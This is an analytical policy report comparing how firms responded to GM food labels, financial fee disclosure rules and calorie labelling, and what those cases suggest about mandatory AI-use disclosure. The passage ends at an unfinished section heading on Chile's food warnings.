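Even a temporary penalty could affect where firms use AI. The Californian retailer has to decide by January 2027 whether to keep its chatbot, so it can't wait for customers to get used to the notice. If it hires staff to send the model's drafts instead and that works, it may have no reason to switch back when customers stop minding the notice.

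## What food companies did when genetically modified ingredients had to be labelled

Firms in Europe have had to disclose genetically modified (GM) ingredients for almost thirty years, which makes GM food the closest precedent for AI labels. The first GM food the United States exported to Europe was a Californian tomato purée in 1996, according to Carter and Gruère's article in Choices. The sellers labelled it voluntarily, and it sold well in Britain because it was cheaper than ordinary purée. GM soybeans arrived later that year, and Greenpeace and other environmental groups campaigned against them. The EU made labels compulsory in 1997.

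The early rules exempted vegetable oil and other foods so heavily processed that tests can't find the modified material. In 2003, the EU extended the labelling requirement to these foods and to animal feed, and lowered the threshold for accidental traces from 1% to 0.9% of an ingredient. But meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed still need no label, according to *Labelling and traceability* by BVL, Germany's food safety authority.

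### GM soy in European animal feed

Carter and Gruère reported in 2003 that shoppers in the EU could hardly find a product with a GM label. In *Questions and Answers on EU's policies on GMOs* (2015), the European Commission also wrote that the EU imported "substantial quantities of GM feed, but very little GM food". European livestock needed the equivalent of more than 36 million tonnes of soybeans a year, but EU farmers grew 1.4 million. In 2013, the EU imported 18.5 million tonnes of soymeal and 13.5 million tonnes of soybeans, about 90% of it from four countries.

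| Supplier | Share of EU soy imports, 2013 | Share of its soybean area planted with GM soy |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 43.8% | 89% |
| Argentina | 22.4% | 100% |
| United States | 15.9% | 93% |
| Paraguay | 7.3% | 95% |

If these countries exported the same mix they grew, at least 83% of the EU's imports were GM, or about 27 million tonnes. The true figure may be lower, since some European buyers pay extra for unmodified soy.

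The trade has not shrunk since. In the year to June 2025, the EU imported 20.1 million tonnes of soymeal and 14.5 million tonnes of soybeans, with the United States and Brazil as the main suppliers, according to eFeedLink (2025). That is 34.6 million tonnes, compared with 32 million in 2013. The German oilseed association UFOP (2026) puts the American share of soybean imports at about 47% for the season up to mid-March 2026, and 94% of American soy is GM, according to government figures in Food Processing's *Will GMO/BE Labeling Hurt Food and Beverage Sales?*

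Most of what happened in Europe is better described as withdrawal from food than as displacement. GM soy disappeared from products that need a label and stayed in products that don't, but that is displacement only if someone moved the soy into feed because of the label. Pig farmers buy cheap soy whether or not margarine makers have to label their margarine, so the use in feed would have existed anyway. Similarly, the retailer that takes down its chatbot and goes on ranking complaints with AI has withdrawn one use and kept another that it would have had anyway.

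The exemption for meat and milk probably still mattered, because it let food companies avoid GM labels by changing a few ingredients. Without it, supermarkets would have had to label much of their meat or find unmodified feed for most of Europe's livestock. Either would have been very expensive, and they might have accepted the label and shoppers might have got used to it.

### Did the labels clear the shelves?

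The European Commission says only that the absence of GM food "may be linked" to the labelling rules, and it also mentions that food companies had unmodified alternatives. The order of events supports this caution. The tomato purée sold well with a label on it, and the campaign against GM soy began before labels were compulsory. Supermarkets also had their own reasons to drop GM food. Several large chains promote themselves as selling only unmodified products, according to a US Department of Agriculture report reposted in Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021). These chains would keep GM food out even if the EU repealed the labelling rules.

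Comparing countries gives more support to the idea that labels kept GM food off the shelves. Carter and Gruère (2003) point out that the EU, Japan and Australia made labels compulsory, and shoppers in all three ended up with no GM-labelled food to buy. GM food was sold throughout the United States, which had no such rule at the time. However, public distrust may have produced both the labelling laws and the absence of GM-labelled food. Europe and Japan had both had recent food scares, and in the mid-1990s scientists had assured Europeans that people could not catch mad cow disease.

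Firms most likely dropped GM ingredients because campaigns had made them risky to sell and labelling meant firms could no longer sell them without customers knowing. Without the labelling rule, a supermarket under pressure from Greenpeace could have left GM biscuits on the shelf unlabelled. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed, so we can't use the European case to estimate how large a disclosure penalty has to be before firms withdraw.

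### Choice and autonomy

Carter and Gruère argued against compulsory labels because GM-labelled food was missing from shops. Politicians had promised "informed consumer choice", but shoppers could not choose GM food, though a French experiment suggested that some would have bought it at a lower price. Carter and Gruère preferred voluntary labels on unmodified food. They reasoned that if enough people want to avoid GM ingredients, companies can profit by selling them labelled alternatives, and everyone else can keep buying the ordinary product.

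The philosophers Robert Streiffer and Alan Rubel replied to Carter and Gruère in *Choice Versus Autonomy in the GM Food Labeling Debate* (2003). Carter and Gruère summarise the reply as saying that they confuse choice with autonomy, and that "narrow economic considerations" can't justify ignoring the large majorities who tell pollsters they want labels. A person can have autonomy without much choice. For example, someone who objects to GM food on principle gains from a rule that lets them trust that unlabelled food isn't GM, even if the rule leaves no labelled food on the shelf.

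Carter and Gruère accept that autonomy is a reason to prefer compulsory labels to no labels, but argue that the polls' question is leading. Almost anyone will say yes to free information, but fewer might if told about higher prices and the possibility that no labels would ever appear. In November 2002, 73% of Oregon's voters rejected a labelling measure.

Streiffer and Rubel have the better argument about what people are entitled to know, but Europe's rule only partly serves autonomy. Someone who objects to eating GM soy can avoid it, but someone who objects to farmers growing it can't tell from a milk label whether the cow ate it. Some member states have voluntary GM-free schemes, which could fill this gap if they cover animal feed.

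### What regulators know about the feed

Authorities review GM feed even though shoppers don't see it. Before a company can sell a new GM soybean in the EU, even if only as feed, it must submit safety studies, a monitoring plan and a method for detecting the crop. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risk to people, animals and the environment, and the Commission and member states then decide whether to authorise it. By April 2015, they had authorised 58 GM organisms for food and feed uses.

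The authorities can also follow an authorised crop after it arrives. Sellers must label the feed as GM, so farmers know that it is, even though shoppers do not. Feed businesses must keep records of their suppliers and of where their goods go. BVL explains that each authorised organism has a code, which must appear on delivery notes and other documents at every stage of the supply chain. The code for one of Monsanto's soybeans, for example, is MON-Ø4Ø32-6. These codes are most useful for products like oil and sugar, because processing removes the DNA that a laboratory would look for, but an inspector can still check the paperwork.

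The EU's safety assessment and record-keeping requirements apply to a GM crop wherever it ends up. A trader who diverts GM soy from margarine to pig feed avoids the label on the margarine, but the soy is still subject to both requirements. They come from rules that are separate from the consumer label and apply whether or not shoppers see the product. Whether back-office AI is covered by equivalent rules is a separate question.

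### Shoppers in Vermont

Vermont's labelling law, Act 120, took effect on 1 July 2016, and a federal law overrode it 28 days later. Act 120 applied to food with more than 0.9% GM ingredients by weight, and manufacturers that left off the label risked a fine of $1,000 per product per day. Several national companies, including General Mills, Kellogg's and PepsiCo, had already announced that they would label their products in every state. The usual wording on the labels was "partially produced with genetic engineering".

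Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues (2023), in *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects*, found that the labelling mandate had no effect on demand. They studied breakfast cereals, a market where three companies with many GM products account for more than 87% of sales. Many American cereals already carried a voluntary seal from the Non-GMO Project, a non-profit that checks ingredients. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why the New Federal GMO Food Labels Are Unlikely to Affect Sales* (2022), Adalja suggests that shoppers who cared about GM ingredients had been using that seal for years, so the compulsory label gave them no new information.

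The political debate had a much larger effect than the label. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, compares sales of 55 new non-GMO cereals in 9,590 grocery stores with how often people in each state searched Google for "GMO". Searches rose when legislators or voters considered a labelling law, whether or not it passed, and the cereals sold better where people searched more. In the published version, differences in awareness linked to these proposed laws explain 36% of the cereals' take-up. Adalja and colleagues acknowledge that searches are an imperfect measure of awareness, because people who already dislike GM food may search for it more.

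They therefore also compared Vermont with Maine, which passed a labelling law at almost the same time. Maine's law never took effect because it depended on other states passing similar laws. The researchers combined Maine counties into a "synthetic Vermont" whose buying habits before the laws were similar to Vermont's. After Vermont's House of Representatives passed the bill in May 2013, three years before any label was due, purchases of non-GMO cereal rose more in the real Vermont than in the synthetic one.

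The labels may have been too discreet to have much effect. Adalja and colleagues describe them as inconspicuous and say that the companies chose not to publicise them. Andrew Stevens and colleagues studied a soup maker that did advertise its labels. Grow's *The Food Label Effect* reports that they compared sales in Vermont with sales in Oregon and Washington and found that the labelled soups sold 5.9% less in Vermont during July 2016, while sales of non-GMO and organic products rose by about 2%. Soup sales recovered after the law ended. The same soups carried the same labels in all three states, so the 5.9% measures the effect of the extra attention that the law drew to them in Vermont and leaves out any loss that the labels caused everywhere.

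Reviews that Adalja and colleagues cite found that people in surveys and laboratory experiments said they would pay much more than this to avoid GM food, an average premium of over 40%. The experiments on trust in AI may overstate lost sales in the same way, but the Kickstarter result comes from money people actually pledged.

Opposition to GM food in Vermont unexpectedly fell after the labels appeared, according to a Quality Assurance Magazine report on surveys compared by Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk. On a scale from 1 (very supportive) to 5 (very opposed), the state's average fell from 3.60 to 3.08, whereas earlier trends had predicted a slight rise to 3.67. Concern rose slightly in the rest of the country. The researchers put the fall in opposition at about 19%, though it is 16% if measured from the predicted score. Lusk had worried that shoppers would read the label as a warning,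 but he now thinks that seeing it on brands they trusted may have reassured them.

The comparison is rough because the national survey measured concern about GM food, while Vermont's measured support for it. Vermonters may also have relaxed because they had won their law, rather than because they saw the labels. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a plain label always frightens people.

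### Why manufacturers replaced beet sugar

Food manufacturers responded to mandatory labelling by changing their recipes. Carter and Schaefer (2018), in *Impacts of Mandatory GE Food Labeling*, studied sugar, which American refiners make from both beet and cane. Almost all American sugar beet is genetically modified and no sugar cane is, but the refined sugars are chemically identical. From 2008 to 2015, their prices were never more than 2 cents a pound apart. In late 2015 and early 2016, Campbell Soup, Hershey, General Mills and others announced that they would switch to cane, and several gave Vermont's labelling law as the main reason. Cane then sold for up to 7.9 cents a pound more than beet, a premium of 27%.

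Statistical tests date the split between beet and cane sugar prices to May or July 2016, and the law took effect that July. Carter and Schaefer estimate that labelling rules lowered the price of beet sugar by about 13% and raised the price of cane sugar by about 1%. Over the following year, this cost beet processors about $400 million and earned cane refiners $40 million.

Economists call this change of recipe reformulation, but here it amounts to withdrawal, since the manufacturer gives up the GM ingredient to avoid disclosing it. Switching can make sense even if the expected loss of sales is small. Suppose a jar of jam contains half a pound of sugar, its only GM ingredient, and earns its maker 40 cents. Even at the widest price gap, using cane sugar costs 4 cents more. If the maker expects a GM label to reduce sales by more than 10%, it should switch. The 35% yardstick for AI also depends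 on the cost of avoiding the label, and falls as that cost falls.

Cereal makers had less to gain from switching sugar alone, because 92% of American corn is also GM. This may be why General Mills and Kellogg's changed their sugar but also labelled their products.

Some manufacturers may have switched to attract customers who wanted non-GMO food, rather than to avoid Vermont's label. Adalja and colleagues found that the debate over labelling had increased demand for such food, and a company that wants the Non-GMO Project's seal can't use beet sugar. The timing of the break fits a response to the law better, but the two motives would have reinforced each other.

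Production quotas largely fix how much sugar American processors sell, so the lower price of beet sugar must have attracted buyers who didn't mind a label or didn't need one. Act 120 covered only food sold for people to eat at home, so a restaurant could have bought the cheaper beet sugar without telling its customers. If restaurants did, the labelling rule caused displacement through the market, shifting a GM ingredient towards uses with no label even though no single firm moved it.

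The price premium for cane sugar was also still there in December 2017, when Carter and Schaefer's data end, even though the federal standard that had replaced Vermont's law doesn't require explicit words on the packet. Carter and Schaefer argue that a company can't easily go back to GM ingredients, because customers and campaigners would see that as a decline in quality.

### Why Europe and Vermont differ

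Food manufacturers in Europe and the United States both tried to avoid the label, and differed mostly in how far they could. European companies could buy unmodified ingredients, and the rule didn't require labels on products from animals fed GM crops. In the United States, where GM crops make up more than 90% of soy, corn and canola, manufacturers would have needed new suppliers for most processed food. When nearly every familiar brand carries the same label, shoppers can't avoid it without changing most of what they buy.

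Americans who wanted to avoid GM food also had the voluntary seal before the compulsory label arrived, whereas in Europe the compulsory label came first, months after a public campaign and in the middle of the mad cow crisis. Vermont's law lasted four weeks, which was too short for supermarkets to reorganise their shelves or for campaigners to start singling out labelled brands. If it had lasted longer, the results might have looked more like Europe's, or the small fall in soup sales might have faded even sooner.

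### The EU's new rules for gene-edited plants

The EU is now removing the consumer label from some modified plants. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants in which breeders edited existing genes or added genes from plants that could be crossed with them. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force in July 2026, but the old rules continue until the new ones start to apply on 17 July 2028.

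Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once an authority has confirmed that a plant qualifies, the EU's GM rules no longer apply to it, and food made from it needs no GM label. Its seed must still carry a label, and a public database will list the plant and the techniques its breeders used. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes, as well as any that breeders designed to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, however small the edit. These plants remain subject to the authorisation, labelling and tracing requirements.

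One reason for the change is that a label is hard to enforce when, according to the regulation, laboratories can't always distinguish an edited gene from a natural mutation. The legislators kept a record at the point where a breeder registers a plant or sells its seed, because they could check it there. A farmer or an organic food company can use this record, but a shopper buying bread would have to know which variety of wheat went into it. *New GMOs* (EUbusiness, 2026) accuses the Parliament of failing to protect consumers, farmers and breeders.

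The new rules will also provide the best test since 1997 of whether the label is what keeps GM food out of European shops. If it is, category 1 foods should begin to appear there after 2028 and category 2 foods should stay rare. If supermarkets refuse both, their pledges and the campaigns probably matter more. The test will be imperfect, because category 1 plants also escape a long and costly authorisation.

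### How far the comparison holds for AI

A GM label, like a plain AI notice, gives only a yes or no about something that buyers often can't detect in the product. Beet sugar is identical to cane sugar, and an employee's reply can be identical to one that a model drafted. In both cases, an inspector needs records of how the product was made.

It is easier to keep records of soy than of AI use. A shipment of beans has a weight, a seller and a port of arrival, and every buyer has a delivery note. An employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot creates no such record unless the employer has set up a log. The EU also authorises each GM crop before anyone can sell it, whereas a retailer can start using a general-purpose model for a new task in an afternoon.

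The costs of avoiding the label also differ. The jam maker pays at most 4 cents a jar to do without GM sugar, and the jam tastes the same. A retailer that goes back to human agents may lose most of the money its chatbot saved, and its customers may wait longer for an answer. Outright withdrawal should therefore be less common with AI than it was with food. Displacement could well be more common, because an employee who sends a model's drafts can do the same job as the chatbot, whereas soy for pigs can't replace the soy in margarine.

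## What financial firms did when fees had to be disclosed

If disclosure rules cause displacement anywhere, they should cause it in finance, where firms and agents can easily change what they sell and how they charge for it. An insurance agent who doesn't want to disclose a commission can recommend a different policy in the same conversation. Financial firms can also split one charge into several fees and choose which of them customers notice.

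### Why hiding fees can pay even in a competitive market

Economists call it shrouding when a firm hides a price or another feature that it could reveal at almost no cost. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain how firms that do this can survive against honest rivals. They imagine a Hilton hotel room that costs $100 to provide. Guests compare room prices when they book and don't think about the additional $20 they will spend on parking, phone calls and room service. The example assumes these extras cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, where Hilton breaks even.

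A rival called Transparent could charge $100, include the extras and warn Hilton's guests about the hidden $20. But a guest who hears the warning can still book Hilton for $80 and avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi. If the inconvenience is equivalent to $10, the stay effectively costs $90, less than Transparent charges. The warning helps guests get a better deal from Hilton, so Transparent has no reason to pay for it. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

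Hilton's low price depends on the guests who buy extras. If a fraction α of guests spend the $20, competition sets the room price at 100 − 20α dollars. An informed guest pays that price and bears $10 of inconvenience, so they prefer Hilton only if 20α is more than 10. Shrouding therefore survives in this example as long as more than half of the guests overlook the extras.

The unravelling argument fails here because these guests don't think about the extras at all. In a survey that Gabaix and Laibson cite, only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. Gabaix and Laibson are doubtful about mandates too, although the fact that no firm will volunteer the information seems a good reason for one. A printer has one useful figure, the cost of ink per page, whereas a bank account comes with thousands of services and no figure that sums up their fees.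 Gabaix and Laibson also expect firms to invent new hidden charges as customers learn to avoid the old ones.

Since May 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission has required sellers of event tickets and short-term lodging to include mandatory fees in their advertised prices. The rule would not cover Hilton's parking charge, because parking is optional. A hotel with a compulsory resort fee could add the fee to its room rate, as the rule intends, or drop the fee and start charging guests who use the pool. To find out which response is more common, researchers would have to track the same hotels' room rates and charges for extras from before May 2025 until well after it.

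### An official fee index in Mexico

*Fettered Consumers and Sophisticated Firms* (Duarte and Hastings, 2012) studies what happened when Mexico's government tried to combine two pension fees into a single figure. Under a pension system that began in 1997, 6.5% of a formal worker's salary went into a personal account, and the worker chose a private company to manage it. The companies charged one fee as a percentage of salary and another as a yearly percentage of the balance. A fee of 1% of salary took 15.4% of the contribution. Few savers took either fee into account. In June 2005, Santander had about 12% of all accounts, even though both of its fees were among the highest.

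In July 2005, the pension regulator introduced a new official index. The index was the total a standard worker would pay in both fees over one year, expressed as a yearly fee on the balance. Companies had to print a table comparing every company's index on the front page of account statements, and workers who wanted to switch companies had to sign a form saying they had seen the table.

The regulator had previously calculated the index over 25 years. Switching to one year gave the salary fee much more weight. Cutting the salary fee by one percentage point now lowered a company's index by about 2.07 points, compared with about 0.98 for the same cut in the balance fee.

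In June 2005, HSBC charged 1.6% of salary and 0.4% of the balance, and its index on the one-year formula was 3.67. If a company with those fees cut the salary fee to 0.6% and raised the balance fee to 2.0%, the first change would take 2.07 points off the index and the second would add about 1.57. The index would fall to roughly 3.17, so the company would look cheaper. The table shows what three workers would pay in a year.

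| Worker | Fees before | Fees after |
|---|---|---|
| Salary of 100,000 pesos, balance of 20,000 | 1,680 pesos | 1,000 pesos |
| Salary of 100,000 pesos, balance of 100,000 | 2,000 pesos | 2,600 pesos |
| No formal job, balance of 100,000 pesos | 400 pesos | 2,000 pesos |

Anyone whose balance is more than 62.5% of a year's salary pays more under the new fees. A young worker would pay less at first, then more as the account grew.

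Savers followed the index. Among workers who switched companies, the share who moved to one with a lower index rose from 40.4% to 63.6%. But more than a third of those who chose a lower index moved to a company that would probably cost them more. Workers who had left formal employment, and so paid no salary fee, followed the index like everyone else, even if they had once earned high wages.

The companies paid closer attention to the formula, and at the start of 2006 and again in 2007 they cut salary fees and raised balance fees. Duarte and Hastings calculate that the change in formula was enough to make this profitable, even if savers had cared no more about the index than before.

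According to the paper's abstract, this response "erased gains to consumers", but the paper's estimates are more favourable to the policy. Expected costs fell by 13.5% overall. They fell by 14% to 22% for the better-paid three-quarters of workers, but rose by 44% for women and 50% for men in the lowest-paid quarter. Low-paid workers spent more time outside formal employment, when a cut in the salary fee did not help them, and they were less likely to switch companies.

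This is reformulation. The regulator had to approve every change in fees, so it knew what each company charged, but its index misled many of the savers it was trying to help.

### Insurance agents who recommended a different policy

The most direct evidence of displacement comes from life insurance in India. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013, *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*) sent trained shoppers to insurance agents and recorded which policies the agents recommended.

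The agents sold three main products. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole life insurance adds a savings plan, and a unit-linked insurance plan (ULIP) is similar but invests the savings in shares. For most customers, term insurance is by far the best value. A 35-year-old man who wanted cover of 500,000 rupees could pay India's largest insurer 25,186 rupees a year for a policy with savings, or 2,767 for term insurance. If he bought the term policy and saved the difference at 8% interest, he would have about 1.32 million rupees at the end, compared with 878,000 from the policy with savings. But agents earned many times more from a whole life policy than from a term policy, because both the premium and the rate of commission were higher.

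From 1 July 2010, agents had to disclose their commission on ULIPs but not on the other policies. The shoppers made 257 visits in the weeks before and after this date, and began each one by asking about ULIPs.

| Policy recommended | Before the rule (149 visits) | After the rule (108 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| ULIP | 83% | 56% |
| Whole life | 15% | 43% |
| Term | 1% | 1% |

Anagol and colleagues estimate that ULIP recommendations fell by 19 percentage points and whole life recommendations rose by 17, after adjusting for the type of insurer, the shopper and the place of the meeting. Nearly all the agents who stopped recommending ULIPs therefore seem to have switched to whole life insurance, which also paid a high commission but didn't require agents to disclose it. Customers were no more likely to hear about term insurance.

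Earlier that year, a separate rule had already required agents to disclose a ULIP's total charges. The July rule added only the agent's share, so agents were probably avoiding an awkward conversation about their own pay rather than about the price. A randomly chosen half of the shoppers asked about commission, but this made no detectable difference to what agents recommended. Agents apparently changed their advice even for customers who had shown no interest in commission. Similarly, a manager might take down a chatbot before any customer has objected to the AI disclosure notice.

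The study has no comparison group that the rule left alone, so it relies on comparing advice before and after the rule took effect. The weekly share of ULIP recommendations dropped abruptly at that point rather than drifting down, which makes the rule a more likely cause. But the mix of agents also changed. The largest state insurer's agents, who favoured whole life insurance more than other agents did, made up 44% of visits before the rule and 58% after. That change can't fully explain the drop, because ULIP recommendations fell by 30 percentage points among agents of state-owned insurers alone. Among private insurers' agents, the fall was only 7 points and could be due to chance. The stock market regulator was also criticising how the insurance regulator supervised ULIPs at the time, which may have made agents wary of recommending them. The study measured only what agents recommended, so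 it doesn't show whether sales changed.

Even so, the agents' switch from ULIPs to whole life policies is much better evidence of displacement than the soy in European animal feed. An agent can sell a whole life policy in place of a ULIP in the same sale, so the agents probably would not have switched anyway. The switch hid the commission from customers, but the commission was still regulated because Indian law had long capped commissions on all life insurance.

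Anagol and colleagues conclude that disclosure rules should treat products alike if they can replace each other. India's regulator has since moved in that direction. Olano's *India’s insurance agents to disclose commissions to clients* reports that the regulator ordered agents to also disclose their commissions on traditional life policies, and that these commissions could reach 40% in the first year.

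### A fee that only some mutual funds could charge

India's mutual funds give an idea of how much money can flow into funds with less visible fees. From April 2006 to January 2008, the stock market regulator allowed only closed-end funds, which take no new money after their launch, to spread their launch costs over several years. Open-end funds, which keep accepting money, had to deduct an entry fee at the start, and this fee appeared on the investor's first statement. An investor who put 100 rupees into a closed-end fund with a 6% launch fee typically lost about 0.005 rupees a day for three years, which is easy to miss among ordinary changes in the fund's value.

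*The Impact of Shrouded Fees* (Anagol and Kim, 2012) reports that 45 closed-end funds opened during those 22 months and raised $7.6 billion. Only two had opened in the previous 66 months, raising $0.42 billion. (The abstract on EconPapers omits the decimal point and gives $42 billion.) From January 2008, new closed-end funds, too, had to charge entry fees, and none opened in the next 20 months. Anagol and Kim estimate that the less visible fee cost investors about $350 million.

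Their 2010 working paper rules out some innocent explanations. Closed-end funds charged about 6% on average and open-end funds 1.75%, although the legal maximum was the same for both. To choose 6% spread over three years instead of 2.25% at once just because they preferred to pay later, investors would have to discount the future at more than 200% a year. The closed-end funds did not perform better either. Before April 2006, both kinds of fund could spread their launch costs, and companies almost always chose the open-end form.

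This rule governed the form of fees and did not require disclosure. Closed-end funds did describe the launch fee, usually in the later pages of the offer document. The case is still relevant because fund companies changed their product's legal structure to keep a fee that customers would overlook. It also suggests that such tactics have limits, since companies stopped launching closed-end funds as soon as the rule treated both kinds of fund alike. Anagol and Kim caution, though, that some investors may have moved to other products with hidden fees, such as life insurance.

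In August 2009, the regulator went further and banned the entry fees, which had mostly paid brokers' commissions. In *On the impact of regulating commissions*, Anagol, Marisetty and colleagues (2017) found no evidence that the ban reduced the flow of money into funds. They think the most plausible reason is that the industry kept paying brokers substantial commissions from other revenue.

### American retirement plans, where hidden fees fell

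Disclosure had a better result in American 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many employers offer. Employers hire outside companies to keep the records and advise on which investment funds to include. The plan pays these companies direct fees, and the funds often pay them indirect fees out of what they charge savers. Indirect fees give an adviser a reason to recommend expensive funds.

In 2012, the Department of Labor required the companies to give employers an estimate of all their direct and indirect pay. Employers had to tell savers what each fund cost and how it had performed. Badoer, Costello and James (2020) found in *I can see clearly now* that plans then replaced indirect fees with direct ones, the reverse of what the Indian agents did. In a 2018 draft covering 39,519 plans, Badoer and colleagues estimated that indirect fees, as a share of plan assets, fell by 36% of the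 average. Total fees fell significantly only in smaller plans, whose employers had probably known least about what they were paying.

Fund companies also launched many new versions of existing funds for retirement plans, with a lower rate for the charge that usually paid for indirect fees. They did not launch more versions for the general public, to which the rule did not apply, so it is less likely that fees were falling everywhere.

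Savers also responded. *Out of Sight No More?* (Kronlund, Pool and colleagues, 2020) compared funds whose yearly costs differed by 0.36 percentage points. After the reform, the more expensive fund's share of its plan's money fell by an additional 0.17 percentage points a year, or about 6% of a typical fund's share. The paper found no similar change when it repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened in other years.

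Not every change was an improvement. Savers also put more money into funds that had done well over the past year, probably because one-year returns usually came first in the table. Where a plan's funds were expensive, savers bought more of their own employer's shares, which were usually listed at zero cost. They saved a little in fees but could lose their job and much of their pension if the employer failed.

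The American rule probably did better than the Indian one because it was harder to avoid. It covered both direct and indirect fees, so an adviser could not avoid disclosure by taking one instead of the other. It also gave the information to employers, who had to consider whether the pay was reasonable, and it exposed advisers to substantial penalties for not disclosing.

The rule's history also gives reason not to rely on regulator records alone. From 2009, plans with more than 100 members had to report indirect fees to the Department of Labor, but not to savers. Badoer and colleagues cite survey evidence suggesting that many employers still didn't know whether their advisers received such fees, perhaps because they left the paperwork to the advisers. The large shift came only after 2012. The new penalties may explain some of it, but the earlier reports to the Department were evidently not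 enough to cause it.

### Gaps and scores in AI rules

California's chatbot law has the same kind of gap as India's insurance rule, since it doesn't cover replies that a model drafts and an employee sends. The retailer has less reason to use the gap than the Indian agents did, because it has to pay the employee, while the agents could earn as much or more by switching to a policy the rule didn't cover. An advertiser in New York is closer to the agents' position because it can avoid disclosure by replacing a generated woman with a generated handbag. A shift to uses the rules don't cover should therefore appear in advertising sooner than in customer service.

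The 401(k) reform suggests closing such gaps by covering every use that can do the same job. A law could require a notice on any reply that a model wrote, whoever sends it. But an indirect fee appears in two companies' accounts, while an AI draft that someone pastes into a reply may leave no record. Unless a broader law also required records, some companies that now avoid disclosure legally might start hiding their AI use instead. Business customers could help because they have more power than shoppers to demand information. For example, a retailer that hires a contractor to answer complaints can require the contractor to explain how it uses AI and write the answer into the contract.

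If lawmakers try to make AI labels more informative by requiring a single score, such as the percentage of a work that AI produced, the score would be easier to manipulate than Mexico's index. That index at least started from amounts of money, while AI use has no natural unit. Suppose a studio must disclose the share of a film's running time that is generated footage, and three minutes of a ten-minute film are generated. The studio can lower the score from 30% to 20% by adding five minutes of filmed interviews, without using any less AI. It can also have a model write the whole script without raising the score, which only counts footage. Food makers can do similar things when a label depends on a calorie or nutrient threshold.

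Several figures are harder to manipulate than one, but people may still look mainly at the first, as the 401(k) savers seem to have done with one-year returns. If an AI label listed the share of generated footage first and the human checks last, studios would have more reason to pad their films to lower that share than to improve their checking.

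## What restaurants and food makers did when calories had to be shown

Since May 2018, American food chains with 20 or more locations have had to post each dish's calories on the menu, next to its price. Indian insurance agents could avoid disclosing a commission by recommending policies the rule didn't cover. A burger chain can't do this because all its food has calories, but it can lower the posted numbers by changing its recipes or its menu. Disclosure should therefore be most likely to improve products in a case like this.

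### New dishes on American menus

Grummon, Petimar and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Calorie Content of Menu Items at Large Chain Restaurants*, followed 59 of the largest chains from 2012 to 2019, using each year's nutrition information from the chains' websites. They compared dishes from before and after each chain began labelling, adjusting for any existing trend.

| Menu items | Average calories before labelling | Estimated change after labelling |
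|---|---|---|
| All items | 399 | −2 |
| On the menu every year | 369 | −2 |
| Newly introduced | 457 | −113 |
| Removed from the menu | 478 | +1 |

Chains seem to have left their existing recipes alone and introduced new items with about 25% fewer calories, so customers who kept ordering the same item probably got as many calories from it as before. Only the change in new items is distinguishable from chance.

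The estimated fall of 113 calories, or 25%, is uncertain. When Grummon and colleagues left out items that stayed on the menu for less than a year, the fall shrank to 62 calories and could have been due to chance. The estimated fall within each category was also smaller than 113 calories, at 42 for new food, 70 for new toppings and ingredients, and 72 for new drinks. Part of the overall fall therefore probably came from chains adding a larger share of drinks and toppings, which have fewer calories than a main course. At "fast casual" chains, which are between fast food and table service, new items had 180 more calories after labelling.

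The result for new items also fits badly with the result for whole menus. About a fifth of a menu is new in any year, so 113 fewer calories in each new item should lower the menu average by about 23 calories, but the whole-menu result was a drop of only 2. Grummon and colleagues suggest that whole menus may take time to change. Their study also had no comparison group, because every large chain had to start labeling at the same time.

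### What changed on English menus, and what customers bought

England has required food businesses with at least 250 employees to show calories since 6 April 2022. *Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets* (Essman, Burgoine and colleagues, 2025) compared the menus of 78 chains in September 2021 and September 2022. The average item fell 2%, from 445 calories to 436. The calorie content of dishes that stayed on the menu did not change. The average fell because chains dropped items that averaged 458 calories and added ones that averaged 434. *Calorie labelling regulations in England* (2025) notes that earlier British and American research also found that chains cut calories by replacing dishes rather than changing recipes.

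Changes in calories varied widely around the average. Burgers lost 103 calories and sandwiches gained 88. Items in pubs and bars lost 52, while those at Western fast-food chains gained 42. Essman and colleagues had no sales figures, so their average gives rarely ordered items the same weight as bestsellers.

The sample may also understate the law's effect because it includes only chains that already published calorie information online seven months before they had to. Chains that kept their numbers private until the law took effect probably had more reason to change their menus, but the main comparison leaves them out.

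Customers hardly changed how much they bought. *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy* (2024) surveyed 6,578 people as they left 330 outlets. Those surveyed after the law took effect had bought about 11 calories more on average than those surveyed before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The survey makes an average fall of more than about 27 calories unlikely. Customers did learn something from the labels, since they underestimated the calories in their meals by 61 fewer than before.

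Kalbus, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling*, used purchase records from a panel of about 7,500 people. They compared England with small outlets in Scotland and Wales, because some large chains had put calories on their menus throughout Britain. They found no evidence of a change in calories bought, but their estimate is imprecise. People in England bought an average of 2,349 calories a week away from home before the law, and the results are consistent with anything from a 20% fall to a 12% rise. The study also used calorie figures from a single point in time, so if a chain made its burger smaller, the burger would have been counted as having the same calories before and after.

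Few people use the numbers. According to *Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy* (2025), the share of adults in England who noticed nutrition information rose from 16% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, and the share who used it rose from 8% to 13.5%. Part of each increase came before the law.

An English restaurant that lowers its calorie counts therefore can't expect many more customers, and it might lose some. Essman and colleagues cite research suggesting that large chains practise "health by stealth", cutting calories, sugar and salt gradually so that customers won't notice. The chains probably hide these changes because they fear that customers care more about taste than calories and will assume that healthier food tastes worse.

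### Chile's warnings and the products just below the limit

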